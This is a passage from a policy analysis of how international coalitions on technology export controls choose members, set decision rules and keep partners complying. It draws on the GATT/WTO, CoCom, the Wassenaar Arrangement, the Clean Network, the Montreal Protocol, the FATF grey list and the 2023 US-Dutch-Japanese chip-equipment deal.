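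The assumption of identical policies also fits some agreements well. Members of the European Union share one external tariff, and most share a currency, whose founders set strict conditions for entry. The closest equivalent in technology policy is a common export-control list. If nine states require export licenses for a machine and a tenth sells it freely, buyers will go to the tenth. Funding for mines or AI safety research is different, because one state's small contribution does not undo another's large one. The same coalition may therefore need a narrow group for its control list and a wide one for its research fund.

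A leading state can bring back the trade-off by insisting on equal burdens. Gilligan describes a model by London, Slantchev and Stone in which a dominant state asks every member for the same share of its national income. Small states will not pay as large a share as big ones, so the dominant state leaves out some small states so it can ask more of the other members.

### What happened to trade as the GATT and the WTO grew

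Gilligan's best example of a broad start is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Twenty-three countries created it in 1947, and the founders turned nobody away for being too protectionist. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, accept that account and report that studies comparing agreements at their founding have found little sign of a trade-off. They study what happens when a body that works by consensus keeps growing.

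They measure depth by how much more two countries trade when both are members. Like Gray in her work on zombie organisations, they use a gravity model, with about 680,000 yearly observations of one country's imports from another between 1948 and 2012. They control for everything fixed about each pair of countries, such as distance or a shared language, and for everything particular to each importer and each exporter in each year. They let the effect of membership vary with the number of members.

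The GATT raised trade between its members by roughly 20 percent in 1948, when it had ten, and by about 7 percent on average over its life. Its effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once membership passed about 60, around 1964. The WTO's effect was largest in 1995, when it had 98 members. Bearce and colleagues put that effect at nearly 50 percent, but the coefficients in their table imply a figure well above that, so the exact size is doubtful. By around 2005, when the WTO had about 148 members, its effect was no longer measurable. Smaller regional and bilateral trade agreements had an average effect nearly six times the GATT's.

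Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus. Any member could hold up new rules, so governments replaced tariffs with barriers that the existing rules did not cover. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it.

The results for the WTO hold up better than those for the GATT. In the main analysis of the whole period, the estimated decline in the GATT's effect is barely larger than its standard error. When Bearce and colleagues switched to an estimator that keeps pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT had no positive effect at any membership size, while the WTO's decline remained. With looser controls, both effects declined, but the GATT's never disappeared. Bearce and colleagues have no comparison group of trade bodies that grew without a consensus practice, so they have not shown that their explanation is right.

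Economists disagree about the average effect of GATT/WTO membership on trade. *Does the GATT/WTO promote trade?* (Esteve‑Pérez, Gil‑Pareja and Llorca‑Vivero, 2019) supports an earlier study that found no clear effect. *On the trade effects of GATT/WTO membership* (Larch, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 186 countries from 1980 to 2016, counting trade within countries as well as between them, and estimates that membership raised trade between members by 139 percent. The GATT already had well over 60 members by 1980, so if this estimate is right, a very wide membership did not prevent a large effect. Growth under a consensus rule still seems to be a real risk to depth, but of unknown size.

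### The Clean Network

In August 2020 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, announced the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Huawei and other Chinese suppliers out of telecommunications systems, especially 5G networks. It grew very fast. The U.S. State Department's *The Transatlantic Alliance Goes Clean* (2020) lists 40 "clean countries" by mid-October, and ShareAmerica's *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data* (2020) gives 53 in November. In January 2021 the State Department welcomed Eswatini as the 60th. Members then included 27 of the 30 NATO allies and 26 of the 27 EU states, and produced about two-thirds of world output. Pax Silica, by comparison, reached about two dozen signatories in its first year.

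The commitments were modest. In the text that the U.S. State Department released with Bulgaria, the two governments "declare their desire to strengthen our cooperation on 5G". The White House's *United States–Estonia Joint Declaration on 5G Security* lists criteria for judging suppliers and calls it critical to move away from untrusted ones, but the step the two countries "intend" to take is to work together on raising awareness among NATO allies. Slovenia and the United States (2020) also listed criteria, and said that foreign investment in critical communications infrastructure should be screened just as rigorously. TechAfrica News' *Eswatini joins Trump's 5G "Clean Network"* (2021) reports a commitment to exclude high-risk suppliers.

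Some governments could join without doing anything new, because Pompeo said that adopting the EU's "toolbox" for 5G security already met the criteria for membership. The toolbox does not name China as a threat, according to Dąbrowski (2021) in *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition*. Germany, the largest telecommunications market in the EU, had long avoided blocking Chinese firms and only began to signal a change in late September 2020.

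A government could act against Huawei without formally backing the Clean Network. Dąbrowski points out that Britain made no clear declaration on the initiative, yet it banned Huawei from its 5G networks and ordered existing equipment removed by 2027. France made a similar decision. South Korea declined to join, saying it would not interfere in the business of private operators.

Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021. The R Street Institute's *A Clean Networks Program Wouldn't Have Prevented the SolarWinds Hack* (2021) urged the new administration to build on the coalition, and Keith Krach, the official who had run it, said the transition team was interested. But the State Department would not tell reporters whether the programme would continue, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biden State Department Sounds Off On Chinese Technology Abuses*. A spokesperson promised a systematic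 strategy in place of "the piecemeal approach of the past few years". The programme's page is now in the department's archive of its 2017–2021 website. The coalition seems to have ended without an announcement or any member leaving.

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Members of the clean network* credits the network with turning the tide against Huawei. The institute is Krach's own, so it is not a neutral source, and the British and French decisions suggest that governments had their own reasons. The campaign may still have made it easier for smaller states to refuse Huawei, which would be a real achievement. But the coalition had nothing to keep it going. Dąbrowski noted in early January 2021 that the State Department had published no plans for regular meetings or an institution. If the sixty members had had more to lose, they might have objected when the network went quiet. However,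 the president changed less than six months after the launch, so we cannot separate the effect of shallow membership from the effect of depending on one administration.

### What to ask of a candidate

The members of a coalition, or the state that leads it, can ask a candidate the following questions or answer them on the candidate's behalf.

- What has it already done at its own expense? Britain's order to strip out Huawei equipment told its partners more than a signature would have. A licensing law in force or a properly staffed office is evidence of the same kind.
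- Does it want more or less than the present members do? If it wants less, it will hold back any later attempt to ask for more, so admitting it makes sense mainly where the members are content with the present level or can go ahead without it.
- Must it do exactly what the others do? For a control list the answer is usually yes, and the candidate should wait until its own rules match. For money or research, the members can write down a smaller contribution, with an amount and a date.
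- What does it control that the members cannot replace? A state that makes an essential machine belongs among the founders even if it is reluctant and needs compensation. A state that makes none of the relevant goods can join later at little cost to anyone.
- What will it be able to block once it is in? If every decision needs consensus, the newcomer gets a veto on its first day. The members may prefer to let it take part in particular projects before it gets a say over the whole agreement.
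- Who would carry on the work after an election, in the candidate's capital or in the leading state's? A named office with a budget is a better answer than a minister's enthusiasm.

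## Setting decision rules and limiting exceptions: CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A coalition needs one rule for making joint decisions and another for letting a member depart from them. Two informal export-control bodies have had different rules. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western trade with communist countries from 1950 to 1994, and any member could block another's sale of an embargoed item. Members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block each other's sales, but any one of them can still stop the rest from adding an item to the common control list, and Russia has done so.

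### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies agreed to create CoCom in November 1949, and it began work in January 1950. The members had no treaty and possibly no written agreement. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), they most likely made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they all approved. Seven states took part at first and 15 by 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the final total to 17.

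Members also kept CoCom out of public view. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that it would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it formal, because the French and others would not acknowledge it publicly, and because parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

CoCom kept a munitions list, a nuclear list, and an industrial list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The first two caused little disagreement. The industrial list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell top-grade items without permission, to sell middle-grade items only in limited quantities, and to report sales of lowest-grade items and monitor how buyers used them.

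A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. Governments could license some less advanced items at their own discretion, according to the National Academies' 1987 report *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. For other items, a government that supported the sale had to ask CoCom for a one-time exception. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and a single objection blocked a request.

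A government could still go ahead after a refusal by invoking its national interest. A State Department official estimated that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments did not submit difficult cases, or raised them directly with the other members, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### American aid as leverage

In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, an American law, provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but the United States never cut anyone off. In CoCom's early years, American delegates agreed to allies' requests for exceptions partly because an approved sale gave the president grounds for continuing the aid. The threat may still have deterred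 some sales, and so may the State Department's annual report to Congress, which listed allied sales by country, product and value.

By 1955 the trade was worth about $2.5 billion and the aid about $2.0 billion. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that whatever leverage had existed was gone, yet CoCom lasted another fifteen years. Aid therefore helps explain why the allies joined but not why they stayed. Some West German officials valued CoCom because they thought the Japanese would be less careful without it. The Japanese government could point to the CoCom list if China pressed it to sell ships or aircraft with military uses. No government the Office consulted questioned the need to keep weapons from the Soviet Union.

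### How exceptions grew

CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. The number of approvals rose and then fell. It averaged about 500 a year from 1971 to 1973, and the figures for later years are below.

| Year | Requests approved | Requests refused | Value approved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,243 | 12 | 119 |
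| 1975 | 1,646 | 22 | 185 |
| 1976 | 884 | 36 | 162 |
| 1977 | 836 | 31 | 214 |

In 1978 the number recovered to 1,035. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, write that exceptions reached "the thousands annually" during the détente of the 1970s, citing Mastanduno's 1992 history of CoCom, *Economic Containment*. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures are lower, but both sources show growth.

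CoCom refused few requests, but its approval rate doesn't measure how many sales the veto prevented. In 1976 applicants withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the 884 approved requests combined. The reasons are not in the records, though some applicants may have expected a refusal. Governments also kept difficult cases away from CoCom.

The United States used its CoCom veto more than any other member and also asked for the most exceptions. It objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977, and it accounted for 2,178 of the 4,423 exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975. One reason for its many exceptions may be that computers made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier. The allies still called it hypocrisy. Lind and Mastanduno write that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members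 did too, and some ignored CoCom altogether. Under Nixon, the United States let the firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had breached CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which ended up in a Leningrad shipyard.

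Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment, also in breach of the rules. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the French government's excuses were that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in vogue, and that CoCom "did not work very well".

French and West German officials had told the Office of Technology Assessment that commercial rivalry would protect the embargo, because firms watch their competitors and do not want them to get away with a forbidden sale. Toshiba noticed what the French firms were doing, but it then made a forbidden sale of its own. Rivals can be good at detecting a breach, but a coalition that depends on them has to give them somewhere to report it and a reason to expect a response.

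Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the discovery of Toshiba's sale had set back a movement in Washington to relax export controls and could push policy back to a harder line, with Congress about to consider new trade and export-control laws. Toshiba had made the sale because the French had already made similar ones, and a harder American line did little to address that reason.

### Erosion or adaptation

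Lind and Mastanduno describe a fairly steady loss of discipline in CoCom. In their account, it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members agreed on a narrow embargo, then weakened as exceptions multiplied and the United States pressed for wider controls. In 1984, according to the press report *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, members were arguing over about 100 American requests for changes to the embargo list, including controls on robotics and personal computers. William Root, who had resigned from the State Department partly over its export-control strategy, said such tactics weakened discipline in a body that depended on willing cooperation.

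Lind and Mastanduno also cite a US Defense Department estimate that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. This is weaker evidence against CoCom than it seems, because much of the narrowing may have come from spying, which no rule on exceptions would have stopped. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that the Soviets had got about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through their intelligence services.

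The case that CoCom adapted starts with its list, which had 285 items in January 1952 and 118 in July 1958, after the Korean War had ended and the Europeans had pressed for cuts. The list stayed at around 150 items from the mid-1960s to 1976, even as exceptions grew. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members agreed to allow no exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. By 1985 they had added certain machine tools, chip-making equipment and software to the list, and had ended a ten-year dispute over computers by taking the less powerful ones off the list. The National Academies' panel concluded that CoCom was "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" and much more reliable than it had been a few years before.

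*COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (Cupitt and Grillot, 1997) sorts CoCom members' cooperative behaviour into six categories and compares 1985–89 with 1990–94. Cooperation increased in most categories in the last years of the Cold War and in every category after 1989, when most theories would predict a decline. Cupitt and Grillot attribute the increase to the members' shared identity as liberal states.

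The two readings mostly apply to different decades. Erosion fits the 1970s, but it reversed in the 1980s once the members felt threatened again. The increase after 1989 is harder to interpret, because cooperation was starting to require less of the members. In 1992 they set up a forum with other states that aimed to relax the restrictions step by step and eventually remove them. As in Barrett's models of environmental agreements, governments find it easier to stay together when they have less to give up.

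### Why CoCom ended

On 16 November 1993 the members agreed to phase CoCom out, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) attributes the decision to worries about economic competitiveness, a feeling that the United States dominated the body, and a concern that the embargo was hindering market reforms in the former communist states. Accounts differ on who initiated the closure. Some credit talks between Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist reported that Germany had demanded it. The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* calls it an American proposal.

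None of these motives has much to do with exceptions or broken rules. CoCom had lost its target, and its members dissolved it while they were still cooperating. They agreed to keep applying its controls at national discretion until they had a replacement, which took more than two years.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement gave up

The negotiators of CoCom's replacement spent much of that time arguing about Russia. At a meeting in the Dutch town of Wassenaar in December 1994, the United States reportedly pressed to begin without Russia, which refused to cancel arms contracts with Iran. The European states thought the new body needed Russia to be effective and legitimate, and they and Japan were ready to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later. The United States gave way in June 1995. Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in July 1996, and it now has 42 members.

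Admitting a former target meant giving up most of what had made CoCom strict. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but they name no target country, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. They tell one another about certain transfers and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, have a system of consultation before arms are delivered to regions of tension or conflict. But no member can hold up another's export, and no committee reviews exports beforehand as CoCom's delegates did every week. Michael Lipson argues that the Arrangement is more than the transparency scheme its critics describe, because members also commit to deny exports to regions of concern. However, members judge for themselves whether they have kept that commitment.

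### How one objection stops a change

The members kept consensus for changes to the common lists. A new item gets onto the dual-use list in four steps.

1. A member proposes an entry, usually with a technical threshold.
2. The Experts Group, a committee of technical specialists from the member states, works on the text during the year.
3. The Plenary, a meeting of all 42 members held each December, adopts the entry only if nobody objects.
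4. Each government writes the entry into its own law. The EU does this for its members in an annual update of its common list.

If one member objects, a proposed item stays off the Wassenaar control list, but its sponsors can try again the following year. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

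Admission also requires consensus, after an applicant has shown that it makes or exports relevant goods and has effective export controls. India was the last country admitted, in 2017. At the December 2025 Plenary, members only "reviewed the progress" of current applications. An application without consensus can stay pending indefinitely, and the members blocking it may never be publicly named.

The members could create a procedure for expelling a state only if all 42 agreed, including Russia. In 1994, some Americans wanted to start without Russia, and the Europeans probably gave their argument too little weight, because the members never had as much leverage over Russia again.

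Unanimity has opposite effects in the two bodies because the default is different. When CoCom's members disagreed about an exception, the item stayed under embargo, so the strictest member got its way. When Wassenaar's members disagree about adding an item, it stays off the list, so the member that wants the least control gets its way. Designers of a coalition should therefore consider what happens when a vote fails, as well as how many votes a decision needs.

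### The chip and quantum items

The Plenary's public statements cover what members agreed on, so outsiders have to infer what Russia blocked from the controls other members later adopted on their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, identifies a Russian veto as the reason members failed to agree on several additions. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed inside the Arrangement.

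These national controls mainly cover quantum computers, advanced chips, and the equipment and technology for making them. France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced chips in February 2024. The United Kingdom followed in March, adding 3D-printing technology, and Canada in June. In September the United States added controls on quantum computing, chip-making equipment, 3D printing, and the technology for a new transistor design known as GAAFET. Japan introduced controls on chips, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes the same month. The British government said it wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system, and the Japanese government said it wanted to supplement the Arrangement.

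The American rule included a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. By then eleven countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, had adopted or announced such controls. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country was eligible for every one. This is the right kind of club benefit, because a country must control the item to get it and signing a declaration is not enough.

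The EU took longer because its common list can change only to match commitments its member states have accepted internationally. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the EU's workaround. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding the blocked items once the member states had confirmed corresponding commitments. They did so in May 2025, and the EU then added a new group of entries for quantum computers and very powerful chips. The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and a longer list took effect on 20 November 2026.

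The new entries show how detailed a non-binding commitment can be. The 2025 controls covered chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of 6,000 or more. The 2026 update also covers data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, the score divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence. If the area were 500 square millimetres, the density would be 4.8 and the entry wouldn't apply. The update also adds several kinds of chip-making equipment and some items outside the chip industry, such as machines for making silicon carbide fibres.

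Meanwhile, the Wassenaar Arrangement itself has kept to less contentious matters. According to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They removed entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights and cameras, which they judged to have no military significance. The statement contains nothing on chips or quantum computers. The next Plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome was public by 5 December.

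In the EU's 2026 update, the changes that came through the international regimes raised the licensing thresholds for several industrial lasers and for batteries, and tightened a few rules, such as those on machines that build DNA. The new controls on chips came almost entirely through the other route.

### Wassenaar minus one

Governments and analysts have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning the same cooperation without Russia, since at least January 2024, when American and EU officials took up the idea. CSIS distinguishes three versions, in which the members could expel Russia, leave and found a new regime, or keep the Arrangement while like-minded states match their controls outside it.

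Expulsion is impossible under the current rules, and an attempt could alienate other members, so the regime might lose several countries. A new regime has more support. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) argued after the invasion of Ukraine that a core group of "techno-democracies" should create one, and Bhandari (2024) explored a new regime modelled on CoCom. But many countries use the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, so dissolving the Arrangement could leave legal gaps. European governments also fear that a new body would openly target China and put their trade at risk. CoCom's members had a common enemy, and Lind and Mastanduno point out that trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of their total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

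So the members have drifted into plurilateral action, which needs no formal decision. This has kept controls roughly current, but it has drawbacks. Controlled goods can move within the EU's single market to a neighbour with weaker rules, which is why the Commission wanted one common list. Firms have to follow national lists that don't quite match. And if the important additions are always made outside the Arrangement, governments will have little reason to send their best specialists to its meetings in Vienna.

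The evidence so far suggests that the Arrangement has lost importance more than function. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the export-control regimes. The states acting outside the Arrangement mostly adopted texts that its members had already discussed. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the EU's extra commitments as ones that member states accepted as Wassenaar participants. Non-members also use the Wassenaar lists, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have similar controls. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), Molnár, the head of the Arrangement's secretariat, called the lists a "public good" and said the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

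If members stopped bringing new chip and quantum proposals to the Experts Group and drafted them elsewhere, it would be a sign that the Wassenaar Arrangement was losing its substance. Russia's presence could cause this. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has used the information members share for intelligence gathering, which gives the others good reason to share less.

### Comparing consensus, majority and opt-out rules

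If the 42 members adopted an opt-out rule for additions to the list, each new entry would apply to every member except those that formally declined it.

| Rule | Who can stop an addition | What an objector can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one member | Keep the item off the list for everyone | The list falls behind the technology |
| Two-thirds majority | Any 15 members | Ignore the result, since it is not binding | Members on the losing side quietly fail to comply |
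| Opt-out | Nobody | Stay outside the entry, on the record | The objector sells the item |

Majority voting adds less than it seems to in a non-binding coalition. In 1962 the United States wanted to keep the Soviet Union from getting steel pipe for an oil pipeline. It knew that Britain would not agree in CoCom, so it obtained an embargo through NATO instead. The West German government made its firms cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling, and the pipeline was finished only about a year late. Britain could no longer block the decision, but it could still disregard it. An outvoted member of a non-binding coalition has in effect opted out, so the coalition may as well have a rule requiring that member to declare that it is opting out.

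A country that opts out of a control does little harm if it doesn't make the controlled item. Russia is not an important source of advanced chips or the machines for making them, so the other members lose little by going ahead without it. But a control on chip-making equipment would be nearly useless if the Netherlands or Japan opted out.

The National Academies' panel wanted CoCom to keep requiring unanimity to add items to its control list, since members will not enforce controls they never accepted, but to drop that requirement for removals. One member's objection to a removal could force the others to nominally keep a control they no longer believed in, and they might then undermine it through lax enforcement. The panel also suggested a sunset clause, under which some entries would lapse at the next review unless members agreed to renew them.

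Both suggestions assume that all the members want the embargo to work. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires unanimity for additions, which gives Russia a veto. A sunset clause that required unanimity for renewal would be worse, because one hostile member could clear the list by refusing to renew entries. A coalition that might one day contain a hostile member can let members opt out of additions instead of vetoing them, and can renew entries by majority vote. It can keep consensus for admission, provided that it can also suspend a member without giving that member a vote.

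### Keeping exceptions under control

The CoCom veto had the right default for exceptions, but it was slow. Members were supposed to answer a request within 18 days. If they did not, CoCom postponed the decision for two weeks, and the requesting government could then ask for further weekly extensions. The United States was the worst offender, where several departments had to approve each reply and some officials had never heard of the deadline. A member could therefore block a competitor's sale for months without giving a reason. A better rule would treat silence after a fixed date as consent and require objectors to give written reasons.

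Secrecy made the delays look worse, because many people suspected members of using the process to help their own exporters. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States had done so and found none, but CoCom published nothing that could have settled the question. The panel proposed a file of past decisions that all members could consult, and a public summary of approved and refused cases after about six months, with commercial details removed. A small secretariat could manage both at little cost.

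A ban on all exceptions is easier to monitor, since any sale is then a breach. CoCom's ban after Afghanistan applied only to the Soviet Union, and the pressure for exceptions shifted to sales to China. By early 1985 the United States was making 70 percent of all applications for exceptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade*. Of its 877 pending cases, 807 were for China.

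## Giving partners lasting reasons to comply

A government that loses a vote or an argument over an exception can usually ignore the result, so it needs a reason to go along. A coalition can offer access to markets or technology, money, or shared information, or it can penalize states that stay out or fall short. Whichever incentive it uses must depend on the member continuing to do its part, and whoever provides the incentive must be willing to keep providing it.

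### What makes each incentive last

Access to a market or a technology is the standard club benefit. It lasts while members cannot get the same thing elsewhere, and it fades as rivals catch up or the supplier starts selling to outsiders. Withholding access from outsiders also costs the supplier sales, so its own firms will lobby against doing so.

Money keeps partners complying longest when donors commit it for several years and pay it in instalments as they finish each piece of work. A fixed amount becomes a weaker incentive as the trade that partners give up by complying grows, as happened with American aid to CoCom's members.

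Shared information, such as a warning about a suspicious buyer or the results of a safety test, can give members a lasting reason to comply because it goes out of date, and they have to stay in good standing to keep receiving it. It also costs little to provide. But governments share their best intelligence only with partners they trust, and in a large group they hold it back from everyone, as Wassenaar members have reason to do while Russia is a member. There is little evidence on how well information works as an incentive, and none of the three cases below relies mainly on it.

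A penalty lasts if the target can end it by complying, and it fades if the states that impose it bear much of the cost or face retaliation.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund and trade limits

The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and aerosols. Industrial countries agreed in 1987 to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years.

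The treaty penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these limits if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty and had supplied the data to prove it.

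China and India, which had large home markets and planned to make many more refrigerators, still refused to join unless richer countries paid for the change. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with extra money if more countries joined, chiefly China and India.

| Date | Membership | Fund budget |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign | – |
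| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force | – |
| June 1990 | – | $160 million for 1991–93, rising to as much as $240 million |
| June 1991 | China joins | – |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins | – |
| June 1992 | India joins | – |
| 1994–96 | – | $455 million |
| 1997–99 | – | $466 million |
| September 2009 | Every UN member state has joined | – |
| 2024–26 | – | $965 million |

The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, project by project. A committee with equal numbers of donor and developing countries approves the spending, and recipients that miss their targets can lose part of later payments. The amended treaty also states that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on the money arriving. If donors stopped paying, recipients would have a good excuse to stop complying, which has probably helped keep the fund going for more than thirty years.

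The sequence of accessions suggests that both incentives worked, but they came so close together that nobody can cleanly separate their effects. South Korea is the best evidence that the trade limits worked, because it exported refrigerators and electronics and expected little from the fund. China and India are the best evidence that the fund worked.

The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. Few firms made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Barrett points out that, by the US government's own estimates, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had cut them. Members that wanted to protect the ozone layer had their own reason to enforce the trade limits, because the limits kept production from moving to non-members. A chip coalition, by contrast, has no cheap substitute to offer a firm that loses the Chinese market.

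### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its forty Recommendations are non-binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

Assessors from other governments review each country's laws, visit it, and rate both its written rules and whether they work. A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, the "grey list". The FATF updates the list three times a year and removes a country after assessors have visited again and confirmed the changes.

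Member governments have to do very little for the grey list to harm a country. The FATF calls for extra checks on customers only when their country is on its shorter black list, but banks treat grey-listed countries as riskier anyway. This avoids the main weakness of the punishments in Barrett's models, where states have to harm themselves to punish another state.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 percent and other investment, such as bank loans, by 3.6 percent. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and a machine-learning method to select control variables.

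These effects are probably too large to take at face value. Countries often end up on the list when their institutions are already in trouble, and investors may be leaving for that reason. Collin, Cook and Soramäki's 2016 study of payment messages between banks found a smaller effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments but sending as many as before. Both results point in the same direction, though, and either gives a finance minister a reason to get the country off the list.

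Critics such as the political scientist Jason Sharman argue that many governments respond by complying only on paper. The FATF's own figures partly support this. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most still had serious trouble making the rules work. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients and emailed thousands of firms worldwide asking to set up anonymous companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

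That last finding suggests pressure does change conduct. But reviewers find it easier to check a statute than the habits of thousands of company agents, so governments put their effort into the statute. In 2014 the FATF began rating effectiveness separately in its reviews, and a technology coalition would be wise to do the same from the start, for instance by sampling actual licensing decisions.

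### The 2023 deal on chip-making equipment

In October 2022 the United States barred its firms from selling China the equipment for making advanced chips, before any ally had agreed to do the same. American firms dominate several types of equipment, but Dutch and Japanese firms made more than 99 percent of the scanners and steppers that print circuit patterns onto silicon. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* judged that China would probably need decades to replace the missing American machines alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

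In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding". The Netherlands and Japan would restrict their advanced lithography machines and would not let their firms take over the sales American firms had given up. The governments published no text, probably so that China would have less to retaliate against. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands had said Dutch alignment "will not be without consequences".

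Washington's offer therefore included secrecy. Washington had also acted before its allies. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could and because it wanted to show that it was not asking allies to bear costs it would not bear itself.

### Why the leader should pay first

Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, explains why allies pay attention to the leader's own costs. She examined about a hundred cases of economic sanctions since the Second World War to see when other states joined the leading state. Partners stand to lose sales, and they suspect that the leader will lift its own sanctions early or let its firms take the business they give up. A leader that is already losing money is easier to believe, and Martin found that other states cooperated more with such leaders. They also cooperated more when an international institution had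 called for the sanctions, because backing out then hurts the leader more.

In 1981 Ronald Reagan ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, to the relief of American farmers. The next year he tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had seen him protect American exporters, and they told their own firms to honour the contracts. Reagan gave up in November 1982.

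### Who lost which sales

American firms could no longer sell the most advanced equipment to Chinese-owned plants, and could sell almost no equipment to plants making advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML had been unable to sell China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, since 2019. In 2023 it also lost the ability to sell China its top deep-ultraviolet models. Japan's export control list included one type of deep-ultraviolet machine that Nikon makes.

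Their total business in China nevertheless grew. The three largest American toolmakers' sales to China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which used estimates for 2024. ASML and two large Japanese firms also did better in China than elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Chinese chipmakers bought older equipment that was still legal and seem to have stockpiled it in case the rules tightened.

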